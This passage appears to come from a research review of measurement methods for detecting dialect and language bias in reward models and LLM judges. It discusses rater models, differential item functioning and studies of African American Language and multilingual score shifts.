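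The human scale adjusts for each annotator's general severity but has no term for how annotators treat each targeted group. Sachdeva's earlier work found that people label comments differently when the comments target their own group, which suggests that annotators do not treat all groups alike.

Noise in the human ratings is another possible cause. If comments about one group are more hateful on average, noisy ratings would make even a perfect LLM appear to flag them too readily. Noisy quality ratings can make a fair reward model look biased in the same way.

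Changing only the targeted group in a comment would avoid both problems, because comparing the two versions wouldn't require a human score. But many slurs and stereotypes have no equivalent for another group, so the rewritten comment may actually be less hateful.

### Severity that changes with the text

In Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking, LLMs that seemed equally good differed widely in severity. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 points less. Yet all 12 LLMs had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, because a correlation ignores any constant shift. Severity also changed between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so an auditor who scored one dialect before an update and another after it could mistake the change in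 severity for dialect bias.

The essays came without information about their writers, so Sunkavalli couldn't test for bias against groups of students, but did test whether the LLMs' severity depends on essay quality, the pattern behind non-uniform DIF. At first the effect looked very large. On average, the LLMs scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. But noisy human scores could produce such a pattern even if the LLMs were fair.

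Each English essay had two human markers, which allowed a better check. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one marker's score and compared the LLMs with the other marker, whose errors should be independent. On two of the four essay sets, the LLMs still favoured weak essays over strong ones. The effect was absent on another set and reversed on the last. An auditor with two ratings per response could use this method to check reward models for non-uniform bias.

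Correcting for an LLM's average severity removes only part of its error. Using 100 human-scored essays to estimate each LLM's offset reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays, which a constant correction can't remove. Offsets also don't transfer reliably between essay collections or scoring formats. Five of 11 LLMs had a significantly different severity on the English essays than on the Brazilian ones, though the two collections also differed in rubric and genre. Asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same Brazilian essays changed some LLMs' severity by more than half a standard deviation.

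A group of texts can also be harder to judge without being judged more strictly. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet models to the ratings of eight people and 17 LLMs for 1,600 news summaries, then measured how far each summary's ratings were from the model's predictions. The LLMs and the people agreed moderately on quality (rank correlation 0.37) but hardly at all on which cases were hard to judge (0.09). With only the expert raters and the larger LLMs included, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty. Checking whether a summary's facts matched the source was harder for the LLMs, and judging its coherence was harder for people.

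The rater-by-group term measures only a shift in scores. If AAL responses were harder for a judge to assess, their scores might be more spread out, and the term would miss this. Comparing the typical size of the residuals in each dialect would reveal the wider spread.

Choi and colleagues measure a different kind of stability, across the four versions of one grading prompt, which they treat as items. Their model gives each version its own slope and thresholds. A judge passes if its ratings have a similar meaning under every version and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality is real rather than estimation error. GPT-4o passed both checks for helpfulness on HelpSteer2, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed both. None of the seven judges passed on every criterion tested.

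Zhu objects to using the 70% rule to test the judge, since the figure also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, the reliability coefficient mentioned earlier rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the range of quality widened, though the judge's error rate stayed constant. If the AAL responses in an audit varied less in quality than the SAE responses, the judge would appear less reliable on AAL even if it made the same number of errors on both. Choi and colleagues also didn't test for DIF, so a judge that passes the 70% rule may still be unfair to some groups.

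### Pairwise comparisons

Many LLM judges compare two responses instead of grading each one. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to such judges:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A,j − λ_B,j)

Here θ is the ability of the chatbot that wrote the response, γ is the advantage of appearing first, and λ_A,j is judge j's affinity for chatbot A. They also add a term for length and combine this model with a many-facet Rasch model, so that comparisons and grades contribute to the same estimates of ability.

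In the combined model fitted to GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench, longer answers had an advantage of 0.16 per standard deviation of length, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.27. The estimate for position was −0.17, which would favour the response shown second, but its interval, from −0.25 to 0.08, includes zero. The estimated affinity for chatbots from GPT-4's own family was 0.41, which would give such a chatbot a 60% chance of beating an equally able rival, but the paper gives no interval for this estimate.

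There are two reasons to doubt the affinity estimate. GPT-4 was the only judge, so the data can't distinguish a preference for OpenAI's chatbots from those chatbots being better, just as ratings can't reveal a bias that all raters share. The paper also reports that the correction raised the affiliated chatbots' estimated ability, although removing favouritism should lower it.

The same approach works for dialect if the auditor has matched pairs and shows each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks the SAE version 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0. Their average, 0.42, is the dialect effect, and half their difference, also 0.42, is the position effect. Without the position effect, the judge would pick the SAE version about 60% of the time. An auditor who always showed the SAE version second would have found no dialect bias.

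Psychologists have an older model for choices of this kind. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that people's impression of each option varies from one occasion to the next according to a normal distribution, and that they pick whichever option seems better at the time. *Technical Report on Visual Quality Assessment for Frame Interpolation* (2019) gives the formula for impressions that vary independently:

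P(A preferred to B) = Φ((θ_A − θ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the impressions. If A is better by one point, it wins 76% of the time when both standard deviations are 1 and 64% when both are 2. A judge that is less sure about AAL could therefore reward good AAL responses less consistently, even if it doesn't penalize AAL on average. The Bradley-Terry model has no separate term for this effect. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) warns that the general version, which also allows for correlated impressions, has too many unknowns to estimate without further restrictions.

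Thurstonian item response models apply this idea to forced-choice questionnaires, which ask people to choose the statement that describes them best. Each statement has a hidden appeal, or utility, which depends on the person's traits:

utility of statement a = μ_a + λ_a · trait + error

*Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) describes how these models use utilities to link traits to choices. Choices alone show only a person's relative preferences, but modelling them as differences in utility lets researchers compare people. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) applies this method to LLMs that answer a questionnaire of 30 statement pairs.

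In these models, DIF means that people with the same traits get different utility from a statement depending on their group. A group difference in μ_a produces uniform DIF, and a group difference in λ_a produces non-uniform DIF. Choices depend only on the difference between two statements' utilities, so if both utilities rise by the same amount in one group, nobody's choices change. These models therefore need anchors just as ordinary tests do.

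When the method is applied to preference data, the people are annotators and the statements are responses. It could then test whether annotators from two backgrounds who value formality equally still disagree about AAL responses. To test a judge, the auditor would instead add a dialect term to each response's utility. This term cancels when both responses are in the same dialect, so only comparisons between dialects provide evidence about it.

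Methods for finding DIF in forced-choice data are less developed than those for ordinary test items. In *Developing differential item functioning (DIF) testing methods for use in forced-choice assessments*, Montoya (2024) approved a plan to simulate what happens when the anchors are biased. The plan covers only uniform DIF. One of its reviewers pointed out that a few biased items can affect a much larger share of the blocks. If six of 60 statements have DIF and each is in a different block of three, they affect six of the 20 blocks, or 30%.

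### Evidence on scalar reward models

No published study appears to fit a rater model with group terms to scalar reward models, or to run a full DIF analysis on them. One of the closest is *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025), which compares the average scores that eight reward models gave to eight demographic groups. It used analysis of variance and a follow-up test of each pair of groups, and for every reward model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs had significantly different averages. Neither method matches responses on quality, so the gaps could be real differences in quality (impact) rather than bias.

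A fuller analysis could use the paired AAL and SAE texts that Mire and colleagues scored. If the auditor assumed that both versions of a text have the same quality, the straight-line model above could estimate each reward model's dialect penalty, including any part that all the reward models share. The estimates would still include the effect of errors in converting texts between dialects. To test for non-uniform DIF, the auditor would also let the slope λ_j differ between dialects.

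## Dialects of English

Research on dialect bias in reward models has focused on African American Language (AAL), and the two main studies reach different conclusions. Mire and colleagues found that reward models consistently preferred standard American English (SAE) when a program had converted the texts, but not when people had written them. Yang found smaller gaps, some favouring SAE and some favouring AAL. Both studies compared scores for paired texts, but Mire and colleagues mainly changed the dialect of the response, while Yang changed the dialect of the prompt.

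### Responses converted to AAL

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve output a score directly. The other five are chatbots trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their score for a response is log(p / p₀), where p is the trained chatbot's probability of writing the response and p₀ is the probability before DPO training.

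The texts came from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. Mire and colleagues left out examples with programming code, because conversion could break the code, and used a rule-based converter to turn the remaining 1,843 prompts and their responses into AAL.

All 17 reward models ranked the responses less accurately in African American Language (AAL). Accuracy fell by one to seven percentage points, with an average drop of four, from about 78% to 74%. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models after a correction for multiple tests.

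Any constant that a reward model adds for the prompt cancels in this test, and so does a fixed penalty for AAL, because both responses are in AAL. The result therefore means that the model is worse at telling better responses from worse ones. If the score gaps follow a normal distribution, a fall in accuracy from 78% to 74% could mean that the average gap shrank by 17% or that its spread grew by 20%. A smaller average gap would mean that better responses lose more points in AAL than worse ones, which is non-uniform DIF. A wider spread could come from conversion errors that affect some responses more than others. Comparing the average penalty for better and worse responses would help distinguish the two explanations.

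Some of the reversals involve safety. When a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN in SAE, one reward model preferred a refusal. When the same question lacked "is" and the possessive ending, it preferred a response that supplied a number. In the SAE version of another exchange, a user asked where to euthanize a sick dog, and a different reward model preferred a sympathetic answer. After conversion, it preferred a flat refusal. Mire and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common dangerous reversals are.

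The researchers also compared each SAE text directly with its AAL conversion. Every reward model gave the SAE versions higher scores on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 and a mean of 0.68. For paired texts, an effect size is usually the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the researchers used that definition and the differences are normally distributed, the SAE version would score higher in 67% of pairs for the least biased reward model and 85% for the most biased. This is a level shift, but the researchers seem to have changed the prompt along with the response, so differences between prompt constants may have contributed.

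A third experiment removes that doubt by scoring both versions of a response under the same prompt.

| Prompt | Average preference for the SAE response (effect size) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| AAL | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.85 |

The reward models' preference for SAE hardly changed when prompts were in AAL, and none of the 17 models preferred AAL replies even then. If the models favoured the user's own dialect, the preference would have reversed or shrunk sharply. Reinforcement learning with such a model would push a chatbot towards answering AAL users in SAE, though whether AAL speakers want replies in AAL is a separate question.

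### Human-written AAL

The clear preference for SAE disappeared on 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them tweets. Six reward models scored SAE higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. Effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of SAE to 0.65 in favour of AAL, averaging 0.07 in favour of AAL.

Part of this pattern comes from the DPO chatbots, which account for the three strongest preferences for AAL. Their scores are sums over every word, so a difference in length between the two versions can change the result. The empty prompt was also an unusual input for all 17 models. Among the 12 that output a score directly, five preferred SAE, five preferred AAL and two showed no significant difference.

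Conversion errors may explain much of why the converted texts received a larger penalty than the human-written ones. Mire and colleagues ran all the texts through a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how typical a text is of AAL. Conversion raised the average score of the RewardBench responses from 0.06 to 0.10. In the human-written pairs, the SAE versions averaged 0.19 and the AAL versions 0.39. The larger penalty therefore fell on the texts with weaker signs of AAL, the opposite of what one would expect if the dialect itself caused the penalty. However, the classifier learned from tweets, so it may fail to recognise AAL in longer and more formal responses.

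Alternatively, reward models may accept AAL in casual posts but penalise it in advice and explanations. Mire and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of responses from AAL speakers in the usual preference-dataset format. If reward models still penalised these natural AAL responses, conversion errors could not be the cause.

They also measured the correlation between how much a text looks like AAL and the score it gets. On the human-written texts, the correlation was negative for nine of the 17 reward models. This is weaker evidence than the paired comparison of two versions of the same text, because it compares different tweets, which may also differ in topic and quality. In the paired comparison, four of those nine models tended to score the AAL version higher, two of them significantly (effect sizes of 0.05 and 0.11).

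### The same answer under two prompts

Yang tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The texts came from ReDial, a benchmark of 1,200 reasoning problems that exist in both SAE and AAL. Each reward model scored the same correct answer under both versions of the problem:

gap = r(SAE problem, answer) − r(AAL problem, answer)

The gap was significant for eight reward models. Five gave higher scores under the SAE problem and three under the AAL problem. The effect sizes in the table are Yang's test statistics divided by √1,200.

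| Reward model | Average gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.48 | 0.42 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, built on the base model | +0.41 | 0.35 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | +0.32 | 0.22 |
| Ai2 Llama 70B | +0.03 | 0.06 |
| QRM Llama 8B | +0.01 | 0.14 |
| Skywork Llama 3B | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.01 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, built on the instruction-tuned model | −0.19 | −0.31 |
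| Skywork Llama 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 |

The direction of the gap also varied by task. Averaged over the reward models, the gap was +0.43 for algorithm problems, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning, with no significant gap for mathematics. Yang reports effect sizes of at most 0.25 for these task averages, although the table shows larger effects in individual reward models. Reward models with widely spread scores influence the averages most. The significance tests also appear to treat ten scores for the same problem as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

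A gap of this kind need not affect how a reward model ranks answers, because it could come from an arbitrary constant added to the score of every answer to the same prompt. Yang found that score levels shift between prompts and that the shift depends on the topic.

It leaves open whether reward models are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the problem is in AAL. They may be, because the language models that Yang tested on ReDial were 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate on problems in AAL. Scoring a wrong answer to each problem as well as the right one would test this. If the right answer's lead over the wrong one were smaller for the AAL version of the problem, the prompt constant could not explain the difference.

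Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Those found only in AAL scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on average than those found only in SAE, and nine of the ten reward models scored them higher. The average gap was 0.44 for Chicano English and 0.40 for Singaporean English, but close to zero for Indian English.

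The prompt stays the same, so its constant cancels when scores are compared, but the words aren't matched on quality. For example, "calculate" is a strange answer to the question in any dialect. The result therefore can't establish a bias towards AAL, though it does count against the idea that reward models penalise AAL words wherever they appear.

### Why the two studies disagree

The difference between a conversation in SAE and the same conversation in AAL has two parts:

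r(SAE prompt, SAE response) − r(AAL prompt, AAL response)

= [r(SAE prompt, SAE response) − r(SAE prompt, AAL response)]

+ [r(SAE prompt, AAL response) − r(AAL prompt, AAL response)]

The first bracket changes only the response, and the second changes only the prompt, as Yang did. In the data from Mire and colleagues, the average effect size is 0.62 for the first bracket and 0.68 for the whole difference. Effect sizes with different standard deviations don't add up exactly, but these figures suggest that the prompt contributes little on average, which is consistent with Yang's finding.

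They also used different reward models and kinds of text. Yang used newer reward models and problems whose answers are either right or wrong, while RewardBench includes general chat and safety questions. Newer reward models may therefore penalise AAL responses less, but finding out would require running them on the RewardBench pairs.

| Result | What changed | Form of the difference | Main alternative explanation |
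|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues: ranking accuracy four points lower | Prompt and both responses | Loss of discrimination | Conversion errors |
| Mire and colleagues: SAE reply preferred under either prompt | Response | Level shift between responses | Conversion errors |
| Mire and colleagues: mixed preferences on human-written pairs | Text, with an empty prompt | Level shift that varies by reward model | Missing prompts and changes by the rewriters |
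| Yang: mixed gaps for the same answer | Prompt | Level shift between prompts, which varies by topic | Arbitrary prompt constants |
| Yang: higher scores for isolated AAL words | One-word response | No bias established | Words of unequal quality |

A reward model's scores can shift with the dialect of the prompt or the dialect of the response, and the difference matters for training. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it cancels a shift that affects them all equally, but not a shift between responses in different dialects. A filter with a fixed threshold cancels neither, so it could discard more answers to users of African American Language (AAL).

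### LLM judges and graders

Evidence on prompted LLMs is also mixed and depends on what they judge. For *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025) collected 394 answers from school pupils. Each contained one of four grammatical features of AAL, such as a double negative or "be" for a habitual action. One researcher copied each answer and changed that feature to standard English, and GPT-4o graded both versions from 0 to 4.

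The original answers scored 0.02 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher. Siedahmed and colleagues note that a gap of 0.2 points per problem could lower a pupil's grade by half a letter. The interval rules out a gap that large, so GPT-4o would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2. The interval is about as wide as it would be for two unrelated sets of answers, so analysing the paired differences could probably detect smaller gaps.

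The test was mild, however, because many of the "standard" copies still contained other AAL features and spelling mistakes. The average grade was about 1.4 out of 4, so the data contain little evidence about strong answers. At least one copy also changed the mathematics, turning a pupil's statement that nobody could pay more than 12 dollars into a statement that anyone could.

Results are less favourable for essay grading. According to Siedahmed and colleagues, earlier studies found that GPT-4 was slightly less biased than human graders but could still react more strongly to AAL features than to poor writing. Essay graders have to assess the language itself, which mathematics graders can ignore.

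Comparing texts side by side may increase the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three LLMs rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets come from the same collection that supplied most of the human-written pairs for the reward-model study. When the LLMs rated each tweet separately, they generally gave the SAE versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. The effect sizes were between 0.59 and 0.69 for being articulate and below 0.2 for determination.

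Most of the gaps grew when the LLMs were given both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes increased by 52% on average. Other Llama models that the researchers tested did not show a consistent increase. These ratings concern stereotypes rather than response quality, but they suggest that an auditor should test a judge in the format it will use, because a judge that seems fair when it grades single responses might be less fair when it compares two.

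### Other varieties of English and other languages

To separate the effect of a variety's prestige from that of its speakers' identity, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) compares Nigerian Standard English with Nigerian Pidgin, which differ in prestige but share a national and racial identity. The paper measures how likely ten language models were to choose positive or negative adjectives for speakers in three housing situations. All ten penalised African American Language and Nigerian Pidgin relative to Standard American English in all three situations. The penalties for the two varieties involved different stereotypes, which is evidence against a single general penalty for non-standard English.

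The evidence on British English concerns training data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) counted words that have different American and British forms. In public datasets for preferences, reward models and safety, 81% of 4.7 million occurrences were American. Mire and colleagues similarly found little AAL in the preference data used to train their reward models. A shortage of examples could make a reward model less accurate on a dialect, but neither count establishes that it did.

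British English would make a good test case because changing "color" to "colour" leaves the grammar and meaning intact. Researchers could use Nayeem and Rafiei's list of 1,813 word pairs to create matched responses with far fewer conversion errors than the rules for converting text into AAL introduce. Nayeem and Rafiei did not score such responses with reward models.

Dialect bias also appears outside English. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues paired sentences from seven German dialects with standard German. Every LLM they tested associated the dialect speakers with negative traits and also showed this bias in decisions about them.

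Studies of Arabic and Bengali have examined whether LLM judges are accurate enough to use on dialects. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) compares an LLM judge's translation scores with human scores in four Arabic dialects. The average gap was mostly below one point, but it ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the judge was too harsh on a dialect. The gap was also larger for the model that translated worst, so a dialect with weaker translations could appear harder to judge. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026), which covers nine dialects, reports that LLM judges lacked explicit knowledge of the dialects' sound features.

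### Remedies

Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang tested a way to correct reward models. The simplest correction would add a constant to the score of every AAL response, but this would leave ranking accuracy within AAL unchanged. It would also leave large score differences in individual pairs, because an effect size of 0.68 means that the differences between paired texts have a standard deviation about 1.5 times the average penalty. A constant estimated from converted text could also overcorrect natural AAL, since the reward models showed no consistent penalty on the human-written pairs.

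Researchers have tested several remedies on LLMs. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give each AAL tweet the rating it had originally given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between AAL and SAE ratings shrank for half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Prompts that asked for fair ratings sometimes worked better, but their effect varied with the wording and between runs.

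A prompt can also change grades for reasons unrelated to dialect. When Siedahmed and colleagues told GPT-4o not to penalise AAL, grades rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standard copies. But the new prompt also stopped requiring a complete explanation for a top grade, so an easier rubric may account for most of the increase. At most, the 0.08-point difference between the two increases could reflect fairer treatment of the AAL features. Naming the dialect is also risky, because Bui and colleagues found that explicit labels increased bias against German dialect speakers.

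One possible remedy is to add more AAL to the preference data. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Aligning to What?*, using GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 preference examples into AAL and training Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. The traits that the model associated with AAL speakers changed only marginally. The researchers measured stereotypes rather than reward scores, so a reward model trained on such data might still rank AAL responses more accurately. A DPO chatbot can itself serve as a reward model, so running the RewardBench comparison on their model would test this directly.

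*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models assigned higher probability to continuations in Standard American English than to ones in African American Language (AAL), even after a passage in AAL. It proposes correcting this with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs. Anyone applying this method to a reward model would need to check that it doesn't also change scores for reasons unrelated to dialect.

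Rewarding dialect features directly does not always produce text that people find more dialectal. *DiaLLM* (2026) compared methods for training models to write Indian, British and Australian English. GRPO produced the highest density of dialect features, but human annotators judged its output the least dialectal in all three varieties.

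## Languages

Auditors can translate a set of responses to get the same content in many languages. Studies of such translations have found that reward models and LLM judges usually rank responses less accurately outside English. Zhou and colleagues found that these models and judges also give weak responses higher scores in languages with less training data.

### The same content in 23 languages

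Zhou and colleagues used 100 prompts from each of four RewardBench categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), in English and 22 other languages. They tested four reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and four LLM judges with 14 to 72 billion. The reward models received only the prompt and response, while the judges also received short instructions, in the language of the text, to give a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

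The researchers calculated average scores and acceptance rates from only the worse response in each pair, because good responses often reach the top of the scale. These results therefore show only how evaluators treat weak responses in each language.

The judges' average scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The researchers converted the reward models' scores to a common scale, and English scored lowest. The table compares these scores with the reward models' average ranking accuracy on chat and safety.

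| Language | Average reward score | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.54 | 83% |
| Hebrew | 0.29 | 80% |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 84% |
| French | −0.30 | 89% |
| Chinese | −0.38 | 86% |
| English | −0.54 | 94% |

The differences between languages were significant for all eight evaluators. Based on the test statistics, language accounts for 0.6% to 6.5% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the evaluator. Most of the rest comes from differences between responses. The test treats translations of the same response as unrelated texts, so comparing each response with its own translations would detect smaller shifts.

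Zhou and colleagues measured how much training data each language has by its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. For reward models, the rank correlation between this share and the average score was −0.81. The correlation was weaker for the judges. There are exceptions, such as Indonesian, which has relatively little data but scored nearly as low as English. Many of the low-scoring languages also use the Latin alphabet, so the effects of data and script are hard to separate. None of the 23 languages has as little data as Swahili or Yoruba, for which the pattern might not hold.

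Mostly the same languages scored highest and lowest across evaluators, but the size of each language's shift varied. Average scores for each language had a correlation of 0.59 between two reward models built on the same language model, and near zero between some other pairs of evaluators. An auditor therefore can't estimate the shifts for one reward model and apply them to another.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), who introduced the translated benchmark in *M-REWARDBENCH*, report using Google Translate, followed by human checks and filtering, although Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work. Translation errors would normally make a response worse, so they don't easily explain higher scores. But a translation program could have removed some of the faults that made a response weak in English.

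Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini (a small OpenAI model) and Qwen3-32B (an open model that reasons before answering), showed the same pattern. English was among the three lowest-scoring languages in every test.

| Judge and category | Highest minus lowest language average (1 to 5 scale) | Rank correlation with amount of data | Acceptance gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 |
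| GPT-4.1-mini, hard chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, hard chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 |

Both judges date from 2025, so the strongest judges of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Lower accuracy with higher scores

The acceptance gap is the difference between the highest and lowest acceptance rates among languages when every language has the same threshold. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the median score for each evaluator and category. Averaged across the four reward models, the gap was 20 percentage points for reasoning, 34 for chat, 37 for safety and 43 for hard chat.

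The reward model Skywork Llama 8B was tested on pairs of responses to safety prompts, and it accepted 23% of the worse responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. A safety filter built this way would let through almost three times as many of them in Ukrainian. The model's ranking accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so accuracy alone would suggest only a modest problem.

Ranking accuracy often exceeded 90%, but one reward model ranked only 56% of Hebrew chat pairs correctly. Even among languages with over 95% accuracy, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

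Accuracy can fall while scores rise because accuracy depends on how far good responses outscore bad ones, while acceptance depends on whether a response's score reaches the threshold. In a hypothetical example, the scores of good and bad responses are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, good responses | 3.0 | 3.2 |
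| Average score, bad responses | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Ranking accuracy | 92% | 76% |
| Good responses accepted | 84% | 88% |
| Bad responses accepted | 16% | 58% |

The reward model gives higher scores in the other language, by 0.2 points for good responses and 1.2 for bad ones, so it is worse at telling good from bad there. Because the increase depends on the quality of the response, this is non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF).

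A reward model that can't tell good responses from bad ones might give both middling scores, raising the scores of weak responses and lowering those of strong ones. The study found that scores for weak responses had a standard deviation of 5.92 in English but only about 4.7 in Hindi, Persian and Turkish, which is consistent with this compression. A direct test would also compare the average scores of the better responses across languages. If those were also higher outside English, compression could not be the whole explanation.

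### Does uncertainty explain the shift?

To test their idea that evaluators have lower expectations in less familiar languages, Zhou and colleagues divide the score of response i in language ℓ into four parts:

score = f(x_i) + β · NLL_iℓ + b(ℓ) + ε_iℓ

The term f(x_i) depends on the content and is the same in every language. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the text is under the language model from which the reward model was built. The constant b(ℓ) is any remaining shift for the language, which corresponds to uniform DIF, and ε_iℓ is error. Since the equation has no term for a language shift that changes with quality, any non-uniform DIF becomes part of the error.

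The researchers calculate NLL by adding up the surprise of each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes at one time:

NLL = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Languages with a higher average NLL tended to have higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 when the researchers combined the four reward models. For individual models it ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest correlation was not statistically significant.

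However, NLL may partly measure the number of tokens. For one reward model, the total NLL was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but the average per token was almost the same (34.0 and 33.5). The researchers argue that dividing by the number of tokens would hide real uncertainty, because models split text in unfamiliar languages into more tokens. But when the average per token hardly varies, the total is almost proportional to the token count. The averages are also surprisingly high, since guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in this model's vocabulary would give an average of 11.8.

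Three measures that don't use token probabilities support the link. One reward model scores five attributes of a response separately, and the disagreement between these scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the average score across languages. The same model's own estimate of its variance had a correlation of 0.43. For two LLM judges, the researchers sampled five written judgments per response and measured how much their meanings differed, which gave correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

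Adding language to a regression that predicted scores from negative log-likelihood (NLL) alone significantly improved the prediction in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category. Language typically explained about 3% more of the variation in scores, but as much as 19% more for Skywork Llama on hard chat.

This result doesn't prove that language has an effect of its own. If NLL is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, some of uncertainty's effect will appear to come from language, much as noisy quality ratings can make a fair reward model look biased. The regressions also leave out the content term f(x_i). Adding a term for each response would make full use of the parallel data by comparing each response with its own translations.

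Zhou and colleagues also compared responses within each language. If uncertainty always raises scores, more surprising responses in Hindi, for example, should score higher than less surprising ones. For reasoning, two reward models showed a significant positive relation between surprise and score in all 23 languages, but for hard chat, one showed a significant negative relation in all 23. These results may also reflect how each reward model scores length, because longer responses have a higher total NLL. They are evidence against the idea that uncertainty raises the score of every response, but they don't rule out that reward models apply a lower standard to some languages as a whole.

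### Correcting scores by language

A simple correction subtracts an offset from every score in a language:

offset = average score in that language − average score in all languages

This has the same effect as giving each language its own threshold. It reduced the average acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. The reduction averaged 60.9% across the 16 combinations of reward model and category.

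The correction also made the average scores of all 23 languages identical, but subtracting the averages guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the method works. The researchers appear to have tested the offsets on the same responses they used to estimate them, so the improvement might be smaller on new responses. On the other hand, some of the remaining gap may be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from only 100 responses, so the highest and lowest of the 23 estimates would differ somewhat even if the true rates were equal.

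An offset can't correct differences in spread. If the corrected English and Persian scores are normally distributed with the same average but standard deviations of 5.92 and 4.69, a threshold at the average accepts half of the responses in each language. A threshold 5 points higher accepts 20% of the English responses and 14% of the Persian ones. The researchers tested the correction only at the median, where differences in spread matter least. Dividing each language's scores by their standard deviation would help with stricter thresholds.

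Neither adjustment would fix differences that affect only some responses. After the correction, 18.8% of the remaining variation in scores came from the interaction between language and response, meaning that some responses scored unusually high or low in particular languages. The figure ranged from 10.8% to 25.3% across reward models. Some of this variation could come from uneven translation rather than the reward models. An auditor could estimate how much by translating each response a second time.

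Developers should estimate offsets from parallel texts, because average scores on other texts also reflect real differences in quality.

The system also has to identify each text's language, and language identification makes mistakes when a text mixes languages. Zhou and colleagues found that these mistakes can lead the system to apply the wrong threshold and accept a larger share of responses than intended. A safety filter could reduce this risk by applying the strictest threshold among the languages it detects, but it would then reject more mixed-language responses that are acceptable. They suggest that changes to training, such as preference data balanced across languages, would be a more lasting solution.

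### Ranking accuracy from 2024 to 2025

Gureja and colleagues made the first broad comparison of reward models across languages. They tested 25 models on their benchmark, which has about 2,870 preference pairs per language for general tasks. All 25 were less accurate on average in other languages than in English. The average drop was about 3% for prompted LLM judges and more than 8% for trained reward models and chatbots used as reward models. The largest drops exceeded 13%.

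Some of the loss in accuracy came from the translations. Accuracy was one to three percentage points higher with Google's translations than with those from a weaker system. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish checked whether the better response was still better after translation. Their choices matched the original labels in 80% to 87% of cases before the researchers refined the data, and in 94% to 98% afterwards. The other languages had no such comparison, so some of the reward models' apparent errors in those languages may be correct judgments about pairs that translation had changed.

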